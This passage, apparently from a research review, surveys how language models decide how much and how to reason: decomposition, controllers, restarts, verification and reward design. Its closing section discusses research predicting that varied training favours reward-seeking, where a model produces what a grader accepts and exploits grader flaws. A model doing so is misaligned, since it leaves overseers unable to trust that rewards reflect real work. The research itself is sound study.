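| One for all questions | 37.2 | 60.2 | 37.3 | 43.9 |
| One per question, fixed in advance | 50.0 | 66.2 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Built during the reasoning | 50.2 | 69.6 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

Fitting the skeleton to the question gave most of the improvement in every column. Building it during the reasoning helped less, and made almost no difference for Llama in mathematics. On these tests, starting with a suitable skeleton mattered more than being able to revise it during the run.

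A larger token budget also reduced the benefit. With a more capable model, Qwen3-8B, AutoMR raised accuracy in mathematics from 77.4% to 81.8% when each answer could use 2,000 tokens, but only from 91.0% to 92.2% with 128,000. A model with many tokens can abandon a poor approach and try another, so a good choice at the start helps less.

### When a fixed division is good enough

DOLORES and AutoMR both adapt to the question, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Roy and colleagues' system removes almost all of these chances by having the model choose the type of task from a short menu, such as searching a text or comparing pairs of entries. Ordinary code then calculates how many parts to make, sends each part to the model, and combines the answers by a fixed procedure for that type of task. The number of calls to the model is known before the work begins, and the process always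 ends.

Roy and colleagues compared a system that divides problems in a fixed way with recursive language models on four tasks, using nine models. The fixed system won all 12 comparisons using the weakest models, 11 of 12 using the medium ones, and 6 of 12 using the strongest. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 35.7%, compared with 13.8% for the recursive language model. Weak models often write faulty code or call themselves too many times, and a fixed division prevents both.

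The largest gains were on a task that required comparing many pairs of entries. The fixed system had the model label each entry once, then compared the labels with code, so the number of model calls didn't grow with the number of pairs. It scored 28.6 percentage points higher on average and was about six times as fast. A person had recognized the structure of the task in advance, and every question of that type benefited.

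Four of the fixed system's seven losses were on questions about large collections of computer code, including one by 62.1% to 55.7% with the largest Llama model. The stronger models wrote programs that divided the code by file or function, or reread parts of it, which the fixed procedures could not do.

A fixed division therefore works best when many problems share a known structure, their parts are nearly independent, and simple code can combine the answers. Totaling a firm's accounts meets all these conditions. But a fixed division can also work when the parts depend on each other. In the Towers of Hanoi, each move starts from the position the last one left, and a fixed division still worked because Meyerson and colleagues had specified in advance what counts as a step. A fixed division also makes sense when the model is much better at solving small parts than at planning, since the model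 can follow a plan written by someone in advance for every problem of that kind.

Even then, making one choice per problem can be worthwhile. When Roy and colleagues removed the menu and treated every question as the same type of task, the small model's score on questions that required adding up information fell from 48.3% to 41.2%. Choosing from the menu takes one call, far fewer than reading a long document takes.

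## Controlling a long run while it is under way

A system that divides a problem at the start has to predict how the parts will turn out. Once the workers return results, it has more information and new decisions to make. Suppose a worker has written a proof whose main argument looks sound but relies on an unverified lemma (a smaller supporting result). The system could ask a worker to prove the lemma, have another worker check the whole argument, try a different approach, or submit the proof as is. Any further work that builds on the lemma is wasted if the lemma is false, but if it is true, trying a different approach probably wastes calls that could have finished the proof.

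Dahal and colleagues, who use this example, built the Meta-Reasoning Agent to make such decisions. Its controller reasons about the run and assigns the work to separate workers.

### From one batch of work to the next

The system stores every worker's output, and every note the controller writes, as an *artifact* with its own identifier. *M<sub>t</sub>* is the collection of artifacts available in control cycle *t*. A worker receives the task *x*, an instruction *g* and a set *C* of earlier artifacts chosen by the controller, and returns a new artifact

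*y* = *W*(*x*, *g*, *C*).

Workers see the whole problem, unlike the workers in Ought's trees, but they don't see the controller's reasoning. The controller uses a short written account of progress and an index of artifact titles instead of rereading the whole run. The titles work much like Ought's pointers, because the controller can open any artifact when it needs the contents.

Each cycle has four stages, and each stage starts with a fresh context.

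In the *assess* stage, the controller updates its account of the run:

*s<sub>t</sub>* = Assess(*x*, *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, Δ*M<sub>t</sub>*; *M<sub>t</sub>*).

Here *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the previous account and Δ*M<sub>t</sub>* is the newly returned work. The semicolon means the stage can look things up in memory but doesn't receive all of it at once. On reasoning problems, the controller also labels each new candidate as likely correct, having gaps, or fundamentally flawed. In the example, it might record that the main argument is promising and the lemma is unverified.

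The *propose* stage lists what the system could do next:

*A<sub>t</sub>* = Propose(*x*, *s<sub>t</sub>*; *M<sub>t</sub>*).

For the proof, the list might include proving the lemma, looking for a counterexample to it and starting a different proof. Dahal and colleagues withhold the remaining budget from this stage to separate thinking of options from judging whether they fit the budget. If the model were shown that only ten calls remained, it might omit a new proof that would take eight, and the next stage could not then compare that proof with a quick check of the lemma.

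The *evaluate* stage makes that comparison and chooses a proposal *ã<sub>t</sub>*:

*ã<sub>t</sub>* = Evaluate(*x*, *s<sub>t</sub>*, *b<sub>t</sub>*<sup>eval</sup>, *A<sub>t</sub>*; *M<sub>t</sub>*),

where *b<sub>t</sub>*<sup>eval</sup> is the budget left at that moment. The controller rates each option as high, medium or low value and decides how many workers it deserves. This is the value of computation estimated in words, with no formula behind it. If everything depends on the lemma, checking it will probably rate above another full attempt.

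Finally, the *dispatch* stage turns the choice into an action:

*a<sub>t</sub>* = Dispatch(*x*, *s<sub>t</sub>*, *ã<sub>t</sub>*; *M<sub>t</sub>*).

For the lemma, the controller writes an instruction specifying what to verify, and attaches the proof and any earlier criticism of it. For a fresh attempt, it may attach nothing. The instruction has to be complete because the worker has no other way to learn what the controller meant. In their prompts for programming tasks, Dahal and colleagues warn that passing on only a short label for an action is the "single biggest failure mode" of this stage. The worker in Ought's bathtub example who was told only "use a jar" had the same problem.

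The controller can also stop the run and submit an artifact already in memory. It can't write the final answer itself, so even a small correction requires another worker.

All of this deliberation comes out of the same budget as the work. If the total is *B* model calls, and cycle *t* uses *c<sub>t</sub>* calls for control and *w<sub>t</sub>* for workers, then

*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *b<sub>t</sub>* − *c<sub>t</sub>* − *w<sub>t</sub>*, with *b*<sub>0</sub> = *B*.

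The four stages use at least four calls per cycle. If the budget is 25 calls and each cycle starts two workers that use one call each, the system can complete four cycles, with 16 calls for control and eight for work. A controller that made each decision in one call could complete eight cycles, with 16 calls for work. The difference shrinks when each cycle starts more workers, or when each worker does more before it returns.

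### The comparison with direct control

Dahal and colleagues compared this system with a Direct Control Agent that has the same workers and can take the same kinds of action. This agent makes each decision in a single call, in one long conversation containing everything that has happened so far.

They used three models and four benchmarks: 30 olympiad-style proofs, 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the 507 problems in LongCoT-mini, and ProgramBench, in which the system must rebuild each of 200 programs from its documentation and behavior. They allowed 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where each worker is a coding agent that makes many calls of its own. The table shows percentage scores, first with direct control and then with the Meta-Reasoning Agent.

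| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 pairings, and the average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. But half the individual gains were under 2.5 points. The smallest, 0.4 points for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, is about two problems out of 507, and the gain for Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2 is three puzzles out of 120. The researchers say they have not shown that every difference is statistically significant. Twelve gains out of 12 would be unlikely by chance if the pairings were independent, but they share models and problems.

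On ProgramBench, the system also outscored two commercial coding agents. With GPT-5.5 it scored 71.5%, against 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex, and with Opus 4.8 it scored 67.2%, against 65.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers replaced both products' built-in tools with a single command-line tool, so their scores may not reflect their normal performance.

### When the overhead pays for itself

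Explicit control can do worse than direct control when the budget is small. On ProgramBench with 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the Meta-Reasoning Agent and 62.7% with direct control. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with the Meta-Reasoning Agent at that budget.

Dahal and colleagues think staged control adds overhead that takes time to make up for. The four calls used for deliberation may be only part of that overhead, since a coding worker uses many more. They also instruct the controller not to stop until a separate worker has verified every feature, and with 400 calls, that checking may leave too few for building the program.

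As the allowance grew from 400 to 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 64.1% to 71.5%, while direct control stayed near 64%. When both were allowed 1,200 calls, direct control used only about 216 (18%), while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them with every model. Direct control is therefore the better choice unless the user needs the higher score.

Part of the difference may come from the instructions about stopping. On reasoning problems, the Meta-Reasoning Agent's prompts make continuing the default and include repeated warnings against stopping too early, while the direct controller's prompts have no such warning. Giving both controllers the same advice would help test this. Still, extra calls alone did not produce the same improvement. With Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled its calls from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7%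 to 65.3%.

The comparison also can't show which part of the design helps. The Meta-Reasoning Agent differs from direct control in its separate stages, short account of progress and access to memory, and the researchers did not remove these one at a time. The short account is a plausible cause, because direct control's history exceeded a million characters in the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, and models often have trouble finding information in very long texts. But a short account omits things, and if the controller wrongly records that a lemma is false, it may never look at the proof again.

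This difficulty is common in research on agents. Zhang and Chang (2026) reviewed 348 studies for *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* and examined 33 comparisons in which researchers replaced a decision-making component and measured completed tasks. They could confirm in only nine of these comparisons that what happened after a decision had stayed the same. They describe a monitor that warned agents about faults and told them how to recover. Agents completed more tasks with it, but moving the same number of warnings to other points in the run made no detectable difference. The recovery advice had helped, but there was no evidence that the timing of its warnings had.

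### Setting effort by the difficulty that remains

The Meta-Reasoning Agent weighs options against a budget. Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead adjust effort to how much difficulty remains. Their system first rates a problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, abstraction and knowledge of natural science, and tracks the four highest. In each round, a model estimates how much of each demand remains, how uncertain the reasoning is, and whether it contradicts itself or goes in circles. The system combines these estimates into an effort score,

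*E* = 0.45 × (highest remaining demand) + 0.25 × (average remaining demand) + 0.15 × 5*u* + 0.15 × 5*r*,

where *u* is the uncertainty and *r* is the risk of contradiction or looping, both from 0 to 1.

For example, remaining demands of 5, 3, 2 and 2, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a risk of 0.1 give a score of about 3.2, so the system chooses effort tier 3. The tier sets a maximum number of new steps, a branch budget for alternative lines of reasoning, and a verification mode. The controller then describes the next action in its own words, and a worker carries it out. The process ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if the evaluator judges the problem solved.

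This principle differs from the value of computation. A problem the model can't solve at all keeps a high remaining demand, so it gets the most effort even if that effort changes nothing.

The researchers tested the system on mathematics, science and programming questions. The table gives the average accuracy over six benchmarks. The best competing method in each case was a version of Meta-Reasoner, which chooses among strategies such as backtracking and restarting.

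| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Best rival | Without demand tracking | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7 | 69.9 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 71.8 |

The full system did much better than answering directly, and it beat the best rival by 2.1 to 2.4 points. Removing demand tracking and fixing effort at the maximum lowered its score by only 0.3 to 0.9 points, so most of the improvement comes from having a controller and a worker take turns, with a progress check in each round. Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that the extra calls add considerable overhead, and that the version without demand tracking may perform about as well with fewer tokens. Gemini also finished about 96% of the problems in a single round, so it had little opportunity to change its approach.

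An estimate of remaining work can mislead, as one example shows. The system had to find the fewest moves that swap two pieces on a network without a collision. It chose a standard algorithm for finding two separate paths, wrote a full implementation, and lowered its estimates of remaining demand and uncertainty almost to zero. In the next round it tested unusual networks and found one in which the pieces could share part of a path, so the algorithm was wrong. The uncertainty estimate rose to 0.8, and the system abandoned the approach and eventually found a correct one. The earlier estimate had measured how complete the solution was, and only a specific test revealed that it solved the wrong problem.

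### Repairing a plan or starting again

When a test does reveal a fault, the system has to decide how much of the existing work to keep. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, analyzes this choice mathematically. Let *d* be the share of a plan that has to be reexamined after something fails. The values of repairing and replanning are

*U*<sub>repair</sub> = *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − *σnδ*<sub>R</sub>(*d*),

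*U*<sub>replan</sub> = *V* − *c*<sub>P</sub> − *σnδ*<sub>P</sub>.

*V* is the value of the best new plan, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, and the two *c* terms are the computation needed. The last term in each line is the penalty for changing the plan, where *n* is the number of actions in the plan, *δ* measures how much of it changes, and *σ* is the penalty for each unit of change. *σ* is high if people have approved the plan or other workers are relying on it. Abandoning the goal has a fixed value *W*.

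The value of repair falls as damage grows, while the value of replanning stays the same, so replanning becomes the better choice above some level of damage. With Tewari's baseline values, repair is better up to about 32% damage when there is no penalty for change, and up to about 65% when *σ* is 0.25. If even a new plan is worth less than *W*, the system should repair slight damage and otherwise give up.

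The damage an error does depends on how the parts of the problem are connected. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, each relying on the one before. If a random lemma turns out to be false, an average of 5.5 lemmas need rechecking, including the false one. If the lemmas instead form two independent chains of five, the average is three. So dividing a problem into independent parts also makes later repairs easier.

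Finding out how far the damage extends takes computation. Tewari shows that this computation, like any other, is worthwhile only if the answer might fall on either side of the threshold. If replanning takes almost no computation and nobody relies on the old plan, the best policy is to replan after every disturbance. These results follow from the model's assumptions. Tewari checked the mathematics numerically but did not test the policy on a working agent.

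Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when restarting helps. They took 47 failed runs by an agent that fixes real software problems, and resumed the agent many times from different points in each run. The share of these continuations that succeeded gives *V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*), the chance of success after the history *h<sub>t</sub>* of the first *t* steps. A restart makes sense when

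*R*(*x*, *B* − *t*) − *V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) ≥ *μ*,

where *R* is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining budget, and *μ* is a safety margin, which they set at 0.10. If 70 of 100 steps remain, and the agent would succeed 40% of the time from a fresh start but only 10% of the time by continuing, it should restart.

They estimate that restarting at the points this rule identifies would raise the success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, assuming the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. When they then tried 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing.

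The largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through a run, and most often at a step where the agent was only reading. In one run, a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code lowered the chance from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, though nothing at that point looks like an error. When four advanced models read the runs and marked the first mistake, the chance of success didn't fall at about two-thirds of the marked steps. An apparent mistake is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to restart. Restarting at the marked steps would have lowered the success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the models also marked mistakes in many successful runs.

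The measured signal isn't yet practical for controlling a live run, since Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations to analyze each failure. Restarting at the points their rule identified also helped less, with a gain of 0.05, for a weaker agent that seldom succeeded from a fresh start.

Restarting a run also means deciding what the new attempt should inherit. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that long summaries of a failed run tend to lock the agent into the same faulty reasoning, and proposes passing on the earlier code changes instead, which the agent can use or discard. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) returns to an earlier checkpoint with a note of what the agent has learned, such as which hypotheses were false. A note containing only the fact that a lemma is false and a counterexample might avoid the problem with long summaries, though neither paper tests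 this directly.

### When to check and when to stop

Checking an answer seems safer than restarting, but it can also do harm. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) distinguishes a *helpful fix*, in which a wrong answer becomes right, from a *harmful flip*, in which a right answer becomes wrong. If an answer is already right with probability *p*, and checking fixes a share *f* of wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of right ones, accuracy changes by

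(1 − *p*)*f* − *ph*.

If 87% of answers are right and checking fixes 30% of the wrong ones, checking lowers accuracy when it changes more than about 4.5% of the right answers to wrong ones. It also uses extra calls. Something like this may explain why the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini. In the runs that Dahal and colleagues sampled, further checking seemed to unsettle answers that were already correct.

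*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) is the source of the 87% figure and the clearest evidence against adding a controller. It tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 on terminal tasks. Small controllers stepped in when commands failed repeatedly, when progress stalled, after every ten steps, and when the agent wanted to finish. They could let the agent continue, abandon the run, or advise the agent to investigate, recover or verify its work. One version chose among these options at random, picking each as often as the main controller had in earlier runs. Each version made 63 attempts across 21 tasks.

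| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost relative to no controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | 1.24 |
| Small language model | 76.2% | 1.47 |
| Specialized decision model | 73.0% | 1.19 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | 0.98 |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically detectable, but all three informed controllers made the runs more expensive. When Vats replayed 53 requests to finish, the decision model would have asked for verification in 29, although 23 of those runs had passed. The model gave higher probabilities to the runs that passed, but it greatly underestimated how often the agent was right.

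These results don't directly contradict the gains from the Meta-Reasoning Agent. Vats tested small controllers that gave fixed pieces of advice to a stronger agent, on tasks that took about 13 steps without a controller. In the Meta-Reasoning Agent, the controller is as capable as the workers and assigns all their work. The Vats study is also too small to rule out a ten-point change in the pass rate, but it shows that a controller needs information about how often the agent succeeds without help.

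Recovery can likewise help some runs and harm others. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compared runs with and without a refresh of the agent's observations and found that the value of a refresh depended on its timing and on the run. A selective refresh policy raised the success rate by 3 percentage points across 300 runs.

The controllers that Vats tested never abandoned a run, even on a task where all 15 attempts ended at a time or spending limit. The models in *BAGEN* (2026) predicted failure more readily. Stopping whenever a model predicted that it could not finish saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That may be a good trade-off when there are many similar tasks and a failure matters little. For a single proof that someone badly needs, letting the run continue would usually be better.

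## Training models to choose how much and how to think

Dahal and colleagues had to include warnings against stopping too early in their controller's prompts. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a model to make such decisions. The model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. Developers don't have to describe a good strategy, but they do have to choose the reward, and most rewards depend mainly on the final answer.

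### Paying for thought only when it helps

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward on the value of computation. Their models receive a question *x*, write a chain of thought *z* (intermediate reasoning in words) and then answer. If *y* is the correct answer, the reward for the chain is

*R* = [log *π*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log *π*(*y* | *x*)] − *γ* log *l*(*z*).

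The part in brackets is the utility. It compares the probability *π* that the model gives to the correct answer with the chain and without it. The last term is the cost, where *l*(*z*) is the number of tokens in the chain and *γ* is a constant, which they set at 0.1. Here are some made-up cases:

| Question | Tokens in the chain | Probability without it | Probability with it | Utility | Cost | Reward |
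|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Hard | 400 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Easy | 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.41 |
| Easy | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.18 |

On the hard question, the longer chain is more likely to give a correct answer, but the gain is smaller than the penalty for 300 more tokens. On the easy question, the penalty for even ten tokens outweighs their benefit. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds no more to it than going from 10 to 20. De Sabbata and colleagues found that a penalty proportional to length also worked adequately, but the logarithmic penalty worked better when lengths varied a lot.

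Unlike the value of computation, this reward can be positive for reasoning that has no chance of changing the decision. A model that already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and always picks the most likely next token, will answer correctly without thinking. A chain of thought that raises the probability to 0.9 doesn't change the answer, but it still receives a reward of 0.41 before any deduction for computation.

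De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four chains for each question. They discarded chains that led to wrong answers, trained the model to imitate the remaining chain with the highest reward, and repeated the process. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own successful chains, but regardless of their length.

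| Model | Accuracy with STaR | Accuracy with the new reward | Tokens with STaR | Tokens with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 64.7% | 157 | 123 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 120 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157 | 114 |

The new reward cut token use by 20% to 27%, and the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. It is less clear whether the models learned to judge how much thought a question needs or just to write less. De Sabbata and colleagues divided the test questions into 4,412 that Phi-2 could answer without reasoning and 2,700 that it could not. The trained models wrote less on the easy ones, but so did models given only a prompt. The worked examples in that prompt were already longer for harder questions.

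### A bad plan that got lucky

A reward for the final answer is an unreliable measure of a strategy, because the solver can carry out a good strategy badly and a bad one can happen to work. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 70% of the time and a bad one succeeds 30% of the time. If the system tries each once, the good strategy does better only 49% of the time. They tie 42% of the time, and in the other 9% the bad strategy does better and training reinforces it.

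Repetition helps. With ten tries each, the good plan comes out ahead 95% of the time. A common training method, GRPO, uses repetition by having the model attempt the same question several times and giving attempt *i* the credit

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the successful attempts each get a credit of 1 and the failed ones get −1. The effects of luck average out over many questions. But every part of a successful attempt gets the same credit, including a detour that contributed nothing.

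Averaging also scores a plan only in combination with the worker that carries it out, so an excellent plan gets a low score if the worker can't follow it. That is the right signal for a developer who will use the same worker after training, but it doesn't show whether the plan or the worker needs improvement.

De Sabbata and colleagues' reward depends less on luck because it uses the probability of the correct answer instead of a single sampled answer. It still gives one score to a whole chain, so a chain with a mistaken step can score well if it makes the correct answer likely.

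### Rewarding each stretch of reasoning for its progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give credit to parts of a response. They divide a model's reasoning into stretches, which typically end where the model writes something like "Wait" or "Alternatively." After each stretch they can interrupt the model, tell it that time is up, and make it answer with what it has. The share of correct answers estimates *J*, the chance of success if the model stops there. The progress made by stretch *z<sub>j</sub>*, following earlier reasoning *c*, is

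*r*<sub>prg</sub>(*z<sub>j</sub>*; *c*) = *J*(after *c* and *z<sub>j</sub>*) − *J*(after *c*).

Training adds this progress, multiplied by a constant, to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Suppose a model working on a mathematics problem would be right 20% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and its reasoning then goes as follows:

| Stretch of reasoning | Chance of success if it stops here | Progress |
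|---|---|---|
| Simplifies the equation | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Repeats the same algebra | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tries a different method | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Checks the result and starts to doubt it | 0.8 | −0.1 |

If the final answer is right, an ordinary reward reinforces all four stretches equally. A length penalty applies to all four, so it discourages the different method as much as the repeated algebra. The progress reward gives them different amounts of credit, and it can credit a failed attempt if the failure makes a correct answer more likely.

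This measure, like the one-step estimate of the value of computation, may give no credit to a stretch of reasoning that only prepares for a later one. The reward for the final answer still gives that reasoning some credit.

A useless stretch of reasoning is neither rewarded nor penalized. The progress in the table adds up to 0.6, the final chance of success minus the initial one, and twenty more rounds of repeated algebra would leave that total unchanged. Qu and colleagues discourage such padding through the way they train the model. One version trains it on successful reasoning cut off at the point where its chance of success was highest. In the other, the model reasons up to a random point, then answers immediately in some attempts and continues thinking in others. Since all these attempts share the same beginning, earlier luck can't make the decision to continue look better than it was.

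The aim is to reduce *cumulative regret*. At each point in the reasoning, there is a gap between the model's chance of success and the best chance any comparable model could have reached by then, and cumulative regret is the sum of these gaps. That best chance is unknown, so training uses progress instead. A model with low cumulative regret does well wherever its budget runs out, whereas one trained only on final answers may do poorly if stopped early.

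Qu and colleagues first examined a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In solutions with 6 to 10 stretches of reasoning, each new stretch tended to help. In solutions with 41 to 45, further thinking often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Stopping earlier and taking the most common of several quick answers worked better, even though it required no new knowledge.

They then trained two small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of test problems.

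| Further training | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| The same, with a length penalty | 50.8% | not tested |
| The same, with a progress reward | 55.9% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues' method beats ordinary training by about one percentage point for each model. They describe its gain as two to three times that of ordinary training, which is correct but makes the difference sound large. For DeepScaleR, the biggest difference on any test was 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on that 30-problem competition set. The saving in tokens is more impressive. On the same set, a model trained with the progress reward matched its starting model's accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens. Across tests, the progress reward was about 1.5 times as token-efficient as the reward for final answers alone.

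The length penalty lowered scores on all five sets, including by 6.4 points on the 2025 competition problems. This is consistent with the penalty teaching the model to commit to an answer too early. A weaker penalty might have done less damage. De Sabbata and colleagues also penalized length but did not lose accuracy, although their questions were easier and needed only about 100 to 200 tokens each.

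### Effort that changes as a side effect

A reward can change how much effort a model spends even when its designer did not intend it to. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares models rewarded only for an exact answer with models that also got partial credit for overlapping words. The models with partial credit made fewer tool calls as their reward rose, while those that needed an exact match kept making more. The models that made fewer calls were no less accurate. In the longest run, training with partial credit alone produced the best score on new questions, 35.2%, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model.

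A rising reward can also give the wrong impression of what a model has learned. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained one of its open models as an agent for office-type knowledge work and subtracted penalties from its reward. The combined score rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but the part that measured task performance rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half the improvement came from avoiding penalties. The agent's average number of turns also fell from 20.0 to 14.1, and its turns became longer. The paper warns that this change may not be entirely due to a new strategy, since it may partly reflect which tasks happened to be in the later batches.

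### Learning to delegate

Training can also teach a controller how to assign work. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to divide problems among much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The trained model, called the Conductor, writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, the model that will carry it out, and a list of earlier results that model may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor told one model to devise an efficient algorithm, then gave its answer to another model to implement in Python.

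A plan gets a reward of 0 if the software can't parse it, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. There is no bonus for delegation or penalty for calls, so a plan that gets the right answer by sending the whole question to GPT-5 scores the same as a successful five-step plan. A bonus for each delegated step might have taught the Conductor to divide problems that one worker could solve alone.

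Even without a penalty for calls, the Conductor's plans averaged only three steps. It typically used one or two for multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and three or four for hard programming problems. Nobody had told it to put more effort into programming. Presumably it learned to because longer plans succeeded more often on those problems but not on the general-knowledge questions. Early in training, its instructions were sensible but didn't include checking the work. Later, it used separate steps for planning and verification.

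The model can learn this from the reward only when plans for the same question get different results. GPT-5 alone answers 99% of one mathematics test set correctly, so nearly any plan that includes it will work on such questions. If every attempt in a group receives a reward of 1, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing about strategy. Nielsen and colleagues chose their 960 training problems partly for difficulty, which makes such groups less common.

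Their method handles the credit problem only by averaging. If a worker makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan, the whole plan loses credit, including the choice of worker and every instruction. Strong workers make fewer mistakes, but they can also rescue a poor plan. A worker told to implement a bad algorithm might notice and write a better one, and training would then reward the instruction it ignored.

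Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, in the same way. By the end of training, the two versions chose each worker about equally often, but the larger one scored higher on programming problems. The researchers attribute the difference to its better instructions. So a model this small can learn which workers to use, but how well it instructs them still depends on its own ability.

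The Conductor beat its best single worker on all seven benchmarks, by 0.35 to 2.7 percentage points. It averaged 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5. Some of that gain requires no division of labor, since using whichever worker was best on each benchmark would average 75.8%. The remaining 1.5 points could come from combining the workers' efforts or from picking a suitable worker for each question. In a separate controlled comparison on three benchmarks, where the workers alone scored much lower, the Conductor averaged 61.9% and the best worker 52.3%.

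The basic Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts, so it can't respond to what the workers find. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that can name itself as a worker. When it does, it sees its earlier plan and the latest result, and either writes a new plan or returns the answer. They didn't reward the model for calling itself either, but they forced one such call in half the training samples to give it practice. On a programming benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the new version shifted work to Claude and Gemini in its second plans, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. It gained one point on science questions and nothing on competition mathematics, while making less than twice as many calls as the basic version.

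Varying the available workers during training also made the Conductor's strategy less dependent on any particular worker. The original version seldom used the weaker open models. After further training with a random selection of workers for each question, it could combine open models well enough to beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, and it did as well as before with the commercial models.

### Strategies that pay off everywhere

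Varied training may also favor unwanted strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will accept and produces that, regardless of the task's purpose.

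This might happen because varied training gives general strategies more practice than tricks for a single type of problem. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems. If they are all of one type, a trick for that type can get 1,000 rounds of practice. If they are split evenly among 100 types, each trick gets only 10, but a strategy that works on every type can still get 1,000. Two such strategies are trying an approach on a small case first and guessing what the grader will reward. When the grader is accurate, both lead to correct answers and earn the same reward. But reward-seeking earns more if the grader has a flaw that the model can exploit.

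*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The amount of variety needed follows an approximate power law in reward-seeking's initial rarity. Real training is far more complicated than the model, and the post presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis.

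Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework against several kinds of training, but it could correctly describe how traits spread and still be wrong about the effect of task variety. To test that effect directly, researchers could train copies of one model with equal computation, some on a few types of task and some on many, and measure how often each copy seeks reward.

Other work supports the more general idea that reinforcement learning selects behaviors in a predictable way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how a behavior will spread, based on how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether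 particular kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common under different rewards. These results make selection arguments more credible, but they do not test the claim about variety.

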